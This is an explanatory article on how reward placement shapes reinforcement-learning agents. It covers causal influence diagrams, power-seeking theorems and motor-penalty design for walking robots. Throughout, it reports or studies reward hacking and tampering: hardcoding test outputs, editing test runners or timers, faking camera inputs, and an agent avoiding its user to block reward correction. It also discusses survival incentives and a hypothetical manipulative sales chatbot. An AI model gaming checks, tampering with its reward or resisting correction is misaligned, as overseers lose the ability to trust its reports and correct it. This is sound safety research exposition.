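# Rewarding an agent's own actions versus rewarding changes in the world

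## Where on the path from action to result a reward can be measured

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program, called the agent, attempts a task, and a person or another program scores the attempt with a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it gets higher rewards in future. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk and to turn language models into assistants that write code and operate other software. They can compute the reward from the agent's own actions, such as the signals it sends to its motors, the words it writes, the tools it calls or the effort it uses. They can also compute it from the results of those actions, such as an open drawer, a program that passes its tests or a satisfied customer. These two kinds of reward can train quite different behaviour, even when they seem interchangeable.

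### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), distinguishes the agent, which makes the choices, from the environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and the next state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The reward function is the procedure that turns observations of the agent or the world into the number, and the grader is the person, model or program that produces the number.

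Training tries to raise the return, which is the total reward still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward in the series is multiplied by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and an endless run of +1 rewards adds up to 10 instead of infinity.

Sutton and Barto's example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans shows why total reward matters. The robot earns +1 for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Driving back to the charger earns nothing, but it may well be the best move when the battery is low. Suppose the battery lasts through half of the robot's searches, and those searches bring in two cans on average. Searching is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, while recharging earns 0 and lets the robot search safely afterward. Recharging is an instrumental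 goal, which an agent pursues because it leads to reward, even though it isn't rewarded directly.

### From command to reward

Between the policy's choice and the number at the end lies a chain of causes:

command → output → change in the world → sensor reading → reward

Consider a household robot that tidies a floor, and a language-model agent with a bug report and access to the code.

| Stage | Cleaning robot | Bug-fixing agent |
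|---|---|---|
| Command | Voltages for the arm and wheel motors | The text of a tool call that edits a file |
| Output | The arm swings and the gripper closes | The tool runs and writes the edit to disk |
| Change in the world | A mug that lay on the floor is in the sink | The program no longer crashes on 29 February |
| Sensor reading | A camera image of the floor | The report from a test run |
| Reward | Minus the number of objects that a program counts in the image | 1 if every test passed, otherwise 0 |

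A designer can measure a reward at any point on the path from action to result. An action-based reward depends on what the agent itself emits: motor commands, text, tool calls or effort. An outcome-based reward depends on the state of the world after the agent has acted. This is broader than "outcome reward" in much of the machine-learning literature, where the phrase means a mark for the final answer. A grader has access only to a measured outcome, which is a reading that stands in for the state of the world. For example, a camera image can show the same clean patch whether the mug is in the sink or under the sofa.

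### The three standard forms

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) lists three common forms of reward function. R(s) depends only on the state, such as the number of objects now on the floor. R(s, a) depends on the state and the action, such as a penalty on the square of the motor voltage. R(s, a, s′) also depends on the next state, so it can give +1 when a mug was on the floor before the action and is in the sink after it. The can-collecting robot needs the third form because the same action in the same state, searching with a low battery, can bring either cans or a loss of 3, depending on whether the battery runs out.

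Many practical rewards combine several of these. In Gymnasium, a widely used software library, the simulated four-legged robot *Ant* receives +1 for each step in which its torso stays at a healthy height, plus its forward speed, minus half the sum of its squared joint torques, minus a small term for contact forces. Each of the eight torques ranges from −1 to 1, so the torque penalty for full exertion in every joint is 4 per step. The robot then has to move faster than 3 metres per second for its reward on that step to be positive.

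Whether a reward is written as R(s, a) or R(s) doesn't determine whether it rewards actions or outcomes, because each form can be converted into another. In *Exercise 17.6* of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, students do this conversion in two steps.

The first step removes s′. Average the reward over all possible next states, weighting each by its probability:

R(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)

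For the can robot, this averaging gives the −0.5 worked out earlier. The reward depended entirely on what happened to the battery, but it now seems to depend only on the action "search". *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that averaging is harmless when only the expected total matters but gives wrong values when risk matters too. The average of −0.5 doesn't distinguish a good haul from a stranded robot.

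The second step removes a from the reward formula by storing the last action in the state. The new state x′ = (s, a, s′) holds the old state, the action and the state that followed, and the reward for reaching it is R′(x′) = R(s, a). For a plain voltage penalty, it is enough to store the voltage with the current state, so that x′ = (s′, a) and R′(x′) = −a². The robot receives the same rewards at the same moments, but the reward is now a function of the state alone. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016) treats each transition as a state in this way. The 2018 paper proves that every problem with a reward on transitions has a counterpart with a reward on states, in which a matching policy produces the same sequence of rewards.

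Working systems routinely store past actions and use them to compute rewards. mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation of a robot-training library, lists a penalty on the squared difference between the current action and the previous one, which requires a record of the previous action. Language-model agents normally store their history. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) defines the agent's state as the environment's state, the interaction history and the task prompt. That history includes every past tool call, so a penalty on the number of calls is already a function of the state.

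In principle, a list of approved actions can also replace any outcome-based reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that the best policies under any reward amount to a list of permitted actions for each state. A second reward that gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other has the same best policies. But whoever writes the list must already know which actions are best, and finding that out is usually the point of training.

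Whether a reward is action-based or outcome-based therefore depends on the causal path that leads to it, not on the notation. If the robot sends exactly the same voltages but the mug slips from the gripper, an action-based reward stays the same while an outcome-based reward drops. If the robot stands idle while its owner puts the mug in the sink, the outcome-based reward still arrives. A reward computed from a voltage stored in "the state" is still action-based, because the voltage affects the reward without passing through the mug, the floor or the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws such routes as diagrams with an arrow for each possible influence.

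### Where the agent stops and the environment begins

All of this assumes a boundary between the agent's actions and their effects in the world. Sutton and Barto draw it surprisingly close to the agent. They place it at "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge", so anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's policy can choose any motor voltage in its range, but it cannot simply choose the angle of the elbow, because load and friction affect that too. The robot's motors, linkages and sensors therefore count as environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The computation of the reward also belongs to the environment, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

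By the textbook boundary, a reward for lifting the gripper to 30 centimetres is a reward for an outcome, even though only the robot's own body has moved. The same is true of a reward for the simulated Ant's forward speed.

The line between actions and outcomes can also shift, because the designer sets it by choosing the states, actions and rewards. Sutton and Barto ask their readers where to draw it for a driver, whose actions might be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. A bonus for pressing the brake pedal gently is action-based if pressing the pedal is the action, but outcome-based if the actions are muscle twitches. Calling a reward action-based therefore means little until someone has specified the actions.

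For language models, the model's output usually counts as the action, and what it receives in response counts as the result. *EnvACE* (2026) treats tool calls and final answers as actions, and tool outputs and user responses as observations from the environment. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) further divide the output into text and structured actions. Text is for people or machines to interpret and, by their definition, leaves the outside state unchanged, while structured actions either query a tool or modify the environment. They use this distinction to contrast two styles of training. In the older style, the model answers a single prompt, the episode ends, and the reward r(a) scores only the response. In the newer style, the model takes many steps and the reward R(s, a) also depends on the state. It can include a task reward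 on completion and smaller rewards along the way.

The definition is convenient, but it omits the effect of a message on its reader. A message that persuades someone to sell a house changes the world even if the agent calls no tools. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) treat people as part of the agent's environment, which seems the better choice wherever a user's reaction contributes to the reward.

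### Hard cases

Some common rewards sit awkwardly between the two classes.

| What earns or costs reward | Where the grader takes the reading | Class | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | At the command, if the policy outputs torques | Action-based | If the policy outputs target positions, a lower-level controller works out the torque, and the load on the joint affects it |
| Energy used | At the motor, after the command | Action-based, as effort | The same command can use different amounts of energy depending on what the arm meets |
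| An answer that matches an answer key | In the text | Action-based | Machine-learning papers often call this an outcome reward |
| A passing unit test | In the test report, after the code has run | Outcome-based | The code is itself text that the agent wrote |
| A thumbs-up | In a person's response | Depends on when the person judges | The same button can record either kind of judgement |

Torque and energy terms are both effort rewards, meaning they reward or penalize the amount of activity. The designer wants to discourage wasteful activity, but energy depends more than torque on how the world responds. mjlab's power term sums the actuators' positive mechanical power, which is force times speed. When a motor pushes against a jammed drawer, nothing moves, so the term is zero. Once the drawer comes free, the same force is penalized.

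Checking a model's answer against an answer key rewards the model's action, though it can look like rewarding an outcome because correctness sounds like a fact about the world. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) gives the usual formula, a function that returns 1 only if the model's final action matches the stored answer. The stored answer exists before the model writes anything, and the grader compares it with the model's text, not any effect of that text.

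When a grader runs a single function in a clean, isolated environment, the result of a unit test depends almost entirely on the code the agent submitted, so the test is similar to checking an answer against an answer key. In a live codebase, the result also depends on other files, installed packages, time limits and the test itself, and the agent may be able to affect any of them.

A thumbs-up can reward either an action or its result, depending on what the person knew when pressing the button. Silver and Sutton distinguish human "prejudgement", where an expert scores an agent's advice without seeing its effects, from "grounded" rewards, which measure those effects. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while a user who says the cake tasted good is reporting a consequence. An overseer's score of a proposed action, given before anyone has observed its consequences,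 is called approval. Silver and Sutton argue that training on prejudgement limits performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. A thumbs-up given as soon as an answer appears is ambiguous, because the reader's pleasure is a real change in the world but whether the advice works is still unknown.

### Every step, or only at the end

Whether a reward measures an action or an outcome is separate from when it is given, though people often confuse the two. A step reward, which is given for a single step of a task rather than at the end, can measure either. A torque penalty applies at every step and measures actions. Sutton and Barto's walking robot is also rewarded at every step, but for forward motion, which is an outcome. A reward given once, at the end of a task, can also measure either an action, such as giving an answer that matches an answer key, or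 an outcome, such as a win at chess.

Rewards for tool-using agents are measured at the same range of points. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes two training schemes with step rewards. One gives feedback on whether the chosen tool matches a reference solution, or at least supports progress towards it. The other uses a trained model to score intermediate states and candidate actions by estimated progress towards completing the task. In *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the actual gain in task progress, credited at the last call of each round, and earlier calls in the round get nothing. That reward is based on outcomes but still arrives well before the end. Conversely, the verifiers that *Learning to Act under Noise* describes give one reward per attempt, and they may check either the final state of the environment or the whole record of what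 the agent did.

The timing of a reward matters a good deal for learning, even when the outcome is the same. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that must escape from a maze. If it receives −1 for every step until it gets out, a quick escape scores better than a slow one. If it instead receives +1 for escaping, with no discounting, it earns the same return whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so it isn't rewarded for speed.

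*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* advises that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture them even when that loses the game. The advice is sound as a default, but the book makes an exception for how a robot moves. In its pick-and-place example, a robot arm gets +1 for each object placed and a small penalty for jerky motion.

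### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from researchers, gives the example of a tidying robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, so it could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. It also reports a real case from 2019, in which researchers trained teams of agents on battles in the video game StarCraft II. The reward counted damage to enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, and the agents learned to stop short of a kill, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. An agent can repeatedly collect a reward for a change in the world if the change reverses.

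Language models now exploit loopholes too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one model family under one test protocol.

Reward tampering is reward hacking that works by changing the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues analyse all three routes. The cleaning robot could rewrite the program that counts objects, or drape a cloth over the camera. If the owner's corrections retrain the counter, it could also avoid the owner whenever the floor is untidy. Pushing a mug under the sofa leaves the program, the camera and the corrections intact, so Everitt and colleagues would call it gaming the reward function, which they exclude from tampering. They also note that a standard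 description in terms of states, actions and rewards is not enough to determine whether tampering has occurred. The designer also has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what the agent was supposed to leave alone.

Papers use the term "reward tampering" differently. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sorts examples from eleven public datasets into categories. If the bug-fixing agent hardcodes the expected outputs instead of fixing the bug, the paper classes this as evaluation gaming. If the agent alters a time limit or patches the test runner, the paper classes this as environment exploitation. It reserves reward tampering for direct changes to the scoring mechanism, such as replacing a verification function with one that always passes. It classes editing an inconvenient test as evaluation gaming, although the test helps determine the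 reward and the broader definition would make it tampering. Rates of "tampering" from different papers may therefore not be comparable, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling the various mechanisms of reward hacking into one figure.

The mechanisms also differ in how easily another model can spot them in a transcript. In Quan and colleagues' tests, the four strongest detectors with full coverage correctly classified 98 to 100% of reward-tampering examples but only 54 to 72% of environment-exploitation examples. The second result is based on at most 43 examples.

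## What each kind of reward gives an agent reason to control

The bug-fixing agent's reward depends on a test report, so the agent can increase it by repairing the program, editing the test or replacing the software that runs the test. A penalty on the length of its messages gives it no reason to do any of these, because message length doesn't depend on the program, the test or the report. Where a designer measures the reward therefore determines which parts of the world the agent can change to increase it. The designer can work out much of this before training starts.

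### Drawing the causes of a reward

Everitt and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a choice the agent makes, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that can vary, such as the position of a mug. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it chooses. For the robot that tidies a floor, two of the routes from choice to reward are:

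motor command → position of the mug → camera image → reward

motor command → cloth over the lens → camera image → reward

An instrumental goal must be something that the agent can cause and that raises its reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a directed path of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the variable, to a reward. Sunlight affects the camera image, but the robot can't affect the sunlight. The robot could scratch a cupboard door, but the scratch wouldn't change the number of objects on the floor. Neither variable is on such a path, so the robot has no instrumental goal to influence either.

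A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and given the actual probabilities, it may have no effect. Everitt and colleagues mention a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. The agent may be able to rewrite this function, so the path exists, but rewriting it would gain nothing. A missing path is stronger evidence, but only if the diagram is accurate. A designer who forgets that the robot's arm can reach the camera will leave out the path through the lens.

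If a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later choices, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn more from it. For example, a robot might wipe the dust off a distance sensor that isn't used to calculate the reward, because a clear reading helps it find the next mug.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the rule in a gridworld, a simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. In one version, the agent's camera shows only four squares near it, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can tamper with this view by visiting two special squares, one of which adds a fake diamond on each visit and the other a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, until an attempt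 to add a fifth clears them all. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input. It requires the agent to change how the reading depends on the world, beyond the range the designer intended. Turning the camera also changes the image, but that is ordinary use. The agent has less reason to tamper when it steers by the same camera, because each fake diamond hides something it may need to see. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can blind that camera without losing its own view. Robots have also fooled real cameras during training.

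Now suppose the designer rewards the pushing action instead, giving +1 whenever the policy issues the command "move right", which pushes a diamond towards the goal if one is in the way. The reward no longer depends on the diamond, so an agent at the right-hand edge of the board can issue the command forever and collect full reward while the diamond stays where it was. If the designer rewards only commands that move a diamond, the reward depends on the state of the board again and is outcome-based.

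| What the agent might influence | Reward for diamonds observed in the goal area | Reward for the command "move right" |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the diamond | On a path to reward | No path |
| Pictures on the lens | On a path to reward | No path |
| Record of past commands | No path | On a path to reward |
| Program that computes the reward | On a path to reward | On a path to reward |
| Whether the agent keeps running | On a path to reward | On a path to reward |

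Rewarding the command removes the agent's incentive both to fake diamonds and to move real ones. It doesn't protect the program that computes the reward. The agent also still has a reason to keep running, because each further command brings more reward.

A more elaborate action-based reward could get the diamond to the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function with access to the full history of actions and observations can check whether the agent has followed one particular policy. On their board, it would reward the agent only for taking one step up and then one step right and then stopping, so fake diamonds would bring no reward. But as with a list of approved actions, the designer must already know the right moves. This reward also doesn't prevent tampering with the reward function, because the original function cannot penalize anything once the agent has replaced it.

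### Removing a path

Designers can also remove a path by changing how the agent plans. Another version of the gridworld has two squares that hold the settings of the reward function:

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is +1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its square. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but walking past the user corrects it. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives sets both settings to +1 and collects everything.

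Another design has the agent evaluate every future plan by its current reward function. Changing the settings then gains it nothing directly. But if the agent foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. This reason disappears if the agent plans as though its current function will govern all its later choices. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. This result depends on some assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that could win other people's cooperation by displaying a changed reward function would have a reason to change it.

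An agent can also treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal that it doesn't yet know. Its only reason to influence the corrections is then to make them more informative, so it heads for the user as soon as possible. This can still go wrong, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences.

In the camera example, one option is to reward the agent based on its internal estimate of where the diamonds are instead of the image. An agent that must predict what it will see after the fakes come off has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds. This works only if the reward function reads the estimate correctly. Otherwise the agent may earn reward from estimates that the function misreads.

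### Why most goals favour keeping options open

A causal influence diagram covers one reward at a time. Alexander Turner and others have asked what large numbers of different rewards have in common. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. In four of them a fruit has the highest value, so those four favour survival, although none of the six assignments rewards survival itself.

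A 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues concerned agents that choose perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to any decision procedure that a change of goal can redirect from the smaller set of endings to the larger one. The argument doesn't apply to a procedure that always walks into the ghost, whatever its goal. The procedure must also be somewhat competent. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewards beyond that room couldn't affect what it learned. They expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and so to show the tendency more strongly.

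Chess programmers have seen a similar effect. They had a chess engine give every position a random score and play against itself at different search depths. The versions that searched deeper consistently beat the shallower ones. The deeper versions tended to choose moves that left their pieces with more legal moves later, since a branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random score.

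The strength of the tendency depends on what the goal is about. A utility function assigns a value to each possible course of events, and Turner compared three kinds. The tendency is strong when utility depends on the whole history of observations, moderate when utility comes from rewards for states, and absent when utility depends on the history of both actions and observations.

A small example with an agent that controls a lamp reproduces all three results. Action A shuts the system down for good and leaves the screen blank, which gives one observation history. Action B keeps the system running, and the agent then makes two more moves, each setting the lamp to on or off. This gives four observation histories: on-on, on-off, off-on and off-off. Each possibility gets an independent random utility from the same continuous range, so each is equally likely to be the best.

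| What the utility depends on | Possibilities after A | Possibilities after B | Chance that the best one lies under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The final state, in which the system then stays | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The history of actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the agent can still issue four sequences of commands after shutdown, even though the screen stays blank. The utility function gives each sequence its own value, so there are as many possibilities under A as under B. With ten later moves instead of two, B leads to 1,024 observation histories, and the first probability rises to 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. The other two probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2.

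The 1/2 depends on the odd assumption that the agent keeps issuing commands after shutdown and that those commands still count. A robot without power sends no signals to its motors. If commands stop at shutdown, A again leads to a single history, and the probability returns to 4/5. The absence of a survival tendency is therefore a result about a mathematical model, and it doesn't necessarily apply to machines with action-based rewards.

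### Random goals and designed ones

An agent with random utilities over its actions also does nothing useful. Turner describes the best behaviour under such a utility function as "random twitching". Turner and Tadepalli compare random rewards for actions with random rewards for states, using the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If each first move has its own random reward, an agent that picks the move with the highest reward dies with probability 4/5. If the random rewards are attached to later states of the game instead, most assignments of reward favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli call the action-based goals "less concerning, but also less practically useful".

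In practice, people design rewards rather than choosing them at random, and a reward's details can matter more than whether it is based on actions or outcomes. A penalty on squared motor torque is action-based, and it gives a robot no reason to stay on, because a robot that is switched off already gets the highest possible value, zero. A bonus of +1 for every motor command is also action-based, but it gives the robot a strong reason to stay on, because a robot that is switched off never earns it. Outcome-based rewards vary just as widely. A robot rewarded once for putting a mug in the sink has nothing more to gain afterward, while a robot rewarded for every minute the floor stays clear can keep earning.

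The grader can also bring the world back into an action-based reward. Suppose a person scores each of a chatbot's replies immediately after reading it. If the first reply flatters or misleads the reader, it may raise the score of the second:

first reply → reader's opinion of the chatbot → score of the second reply

The agent now has reason to control the reader's opinion, even though every score is for text. Approval-based training has the same weakness, because the agent's earlier actions may have influenced the human overseer who scores its proposed action. With a fixed scoring program, the agent can't raise its scores by changing people's opinions, unless the developers retrain the program on new human feedback.

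### A system that only writes text

Turner and a critic debated a related case online, a sales chatbot that can only make text appear on a customer's screen. Turner argued that most goals would give such a system no reason to take control of anything. By assumption, it can keep writing no matter what happens in the world, so no event can add or remove choices. Every message can be followed by the same number of possible continuations.

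The critic imagined a message that manipulates the customer into starting a process, which then takes over computers across the internet and records enormous payments to the company. If the reward is the amount the customer pays, the best policy must send this message or do something else that earns at least as much reward. Turner accepted that this particular reward could lead to complicated behaviour, but asked why most rewards would.

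The critic then objected more generally that adding a log of past actions to the description of an environment turns it into an evenly branching tree, and that it would be strange if a harmless record removed an agent's incentive to survive. Turner replied that the original rewards ignore the log, so they still favour the same behaviour. But the meaning of "most rewards" changes, because a reward chosen at random in the enlarged environment will usually depend on the log. The critic also suggested that a security camera filming a robot might serve as a natural log. Turner answered that a destroyed robot can no longer affect the recording, whereas the imagined log continues to record its choices.

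Turner's argument holds for a system whose score depends only on its text, but the critic's chatbot is rewarded for payments. Its reward is therefore outcome-based, even though its output is text. Influencing the customer or the payment system could increase that reward, so the chatbot has reason to control both, and limiting it to text doesn't remove that incentive. Most rewards don't create this incentive, but that doesn't help if the developer has chosen one that does.

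### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such counting arguments reveal about the danger from advanced AI, chiefly the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. A prediction of catastrophe requires that a wide range of agents would pursue some goal far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem shows only that most rewards favour keeping options open, a mismatch Thorstad calls "premise shifting". Money is useful for many purposes, but it doesn't follow that most people would rob a bank if they could get away with it.

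Thorstad also sees a "wise fool" problem: the agents in these arguments are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet their thinking is modelled with simple reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli had already moved beyond perfect reward-maximisers, and they speculated that highly capable trained agents would show the same tendencies. Thorstad replies that this speculation needs a separate argument. Thorstad raises a similar objection about "amorality". There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but this doesn't make a person with moderate moral motivation likely to harm her.

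The remaining two objections concern the designer. "Designer neutrality" is the practice of assuming almost nothing about how people choose rewards. Thorstad argues that this shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. "Threat durability" concerns whether a danger would survive a simple fix. Thorstad proposes a fix called Dreamland, in which the designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it.

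The lamp example works the same way. Suppose the agent can choose among eight harmless screensaver sequences after shutdown. Shutdown (A) then leads to eight observation histories and B to four, so a random utility favours shutdown with probability 2/3. Thorstad argues that either reply to Dreamland raises a problem. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that the harmless states are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If it would enter Dreamland, the threat has an easy solution.

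The Dreamland objection is the most damaging of the five because it shows that the result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. It applies equally to Turner's reassuring result about actions. The 1/2 in the lamp example comes only from counting four sequences of useless commands after shutdown as four separate possibilities. Neither this 1/2 nor the alarming 4/5 is a forecast of what a trained system will do.

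These objections don't weaken the path rule, which concerns a known reward and doesn't depend on counting how many rewards would give an agent the same reason. The can-collecting robot has a reason to keep its battery charged even if most other rewards wouldn't give it one. But the path rule describes what would increase reward, and Thorstad's point about moral motivation raises the question of whether a trained agent is pursuing something else.

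### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

Turner later came to think that much of this work, including his own, had too readily treated reward as the agent's goal. His warning is now known by the phrase "reward is not the optimization target". In common training methods called policy gradients, the training program uses the reward to adjust the network, making actions that came before a high reward more likely in similar situations. The policy doesn't read the reward as an instruction and try to follow it.

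Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever processes in the network led it to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. If the bin is the only red object in the room, high reward in training doesn't show whether the robot aims to tidy up, to put things into red containers or to obtain reward. Turner and Tadepalli similarly caution that reward changes how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that it will robustly seek reward in new situations.

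Under the path rule, a path through the test file means only that training will strengthen test-editing if the policy tries it and receives more reward. The policy may not think of editing the test. But an agent that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward could find the path without ever having taken it. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that maximise reward, and expect the incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them.

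Some people disagree with Turner about how widely the warning applies. The forum question *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* records the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The algorithm alone may not determine whether a system seeks reward, since a network trained without explicit planning could still learn to seek it, and a system that plans could learn to seek something else.

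Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, after language models began exploiting flawed tests. He distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests, from trying to increase the reward number for its own sake, and argues that nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind. He cites an earlier Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to tamper in that model, but it doesn't show what the model was pursuing in the other trials.

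Turner also withdrew one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training could hardly reinforce thoughts about it. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

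Commenters on the post questioned how much the distinction matters in practice. One described OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, as wanting to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, which could include tampering with tests, but doubted that o3 would overwrite its reward if it could. Another gave the example of an AI that had to make a function run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero seconds. A third proposed classifying such cases by where the agent intervenes on the causal chain, and counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. On that view, the AI did much the same thing as the gridworld agent with its fake diamonds, whatever its motive.

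Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes reward-seeking more seriously and reports signs that some current models show variants of it. It proposes a direct test, in which developers honestly offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model might not believe the offer, and training the model to pass the test could teach it to hide the behaviour.

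Redwood Research also distinguishes agents that seek reward for a whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, from agents that seek only the return on their current action. If a single reward arrives at the end, the two behave alike in ordinary use. The episode-seeking agent may be more dangerous, because taking control of anything important would usually require many coordinated actions. The length of the episode also affects the danger. An agent that receives its reward after building one training environment has little time to gain from seizing power, far less than one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode.

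## Robots: rewards and penalties on motor commands

Engineers who train walking robots usually base the reward on both outcomes and actions. They reward the robot for moving at a commanded speed, which is an outcome, and subtract penalties for how it uses its motors. The size of these penalties can determine whether the robot walks, stands still or falls over.

### The usual sum

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, train seven simulated legged robots, five with four legs and two humanoids. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of terms. The main positive term compares the commanded horizontal velocity c with the robot's actual velocity v:

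exp(−‖c − v‖² / 0.25)

This equals 1 when the two match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Most of the other terms are penalties, and those on the motors have standard forms. In the table, τ is the torque at a joint, q̇ is the joint's speed, q̈ is its acceleration and aₜ is the policy's command at step t. Each sum is over all the joints.

| Penalty | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
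| Torque | Σ τ² | Strong forces at the joints |
| Energy | Σ τ · q̇ | Mechanical work by the motors |
| Joint acceleration | Σ q̈² | Jerky movement |
| Action rate | Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Sudden changes of command |

The energy formula comes from *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), and the other three come from Sabatini and colleagues. The action-rate penalty is the only one that depends solely on the policy's output. These policies output target joint positions, so torque and energy also depend on the load, and joint acceleration is strictly an outcome.

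The weights are small because the squared quantities they multiply are large. For the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, the torque weight is 0.0002. If every motor exerts 10 newton-metres, the penalty is 0.0002 × 12 × 10² = 0.24 per step, compared with a maximum reward of 1.5 for matching the commanded velocity.

Such terms are still standard. Sabatini and colleagues took their reward functions unchanged from earlier work that used a different training algorithm. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) compare their method with a 21-term reward for the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. Thirteen of the terms are penalties, including ones on joint acceleration and action rate, but not torque.

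When Xing and colleagues rewarded velocity alone, with no penalties on motor commands, the Go2 learned to vibrate its legs, and a simulated two-legged walker learned to scoot along with its torso dragging on the ground. Both earned high reward. They avoided this by filling a quarter of the training data with movements from a model-predictive controller, a program that repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot. The Go2 then learned to trot in all five training runs and used less torque on average than with the 21-term reward. But the controller's own objective penalizes torque, so the designer has only moved the effort penalty to another program.

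### When standing still wins

Suppose walking earns a robot 0.5 per step for speed and incurs a torque penalty of 0.4, while standing still earns zero and incurs no penalty. Walking has a net reward of 0.1 per step, so the robot should walk. If the designer doubles the penalty, the net reward for walking falls to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the robot should stand still. Walking and standing still give equal rewards when the penalty is only 25% larger than the original.

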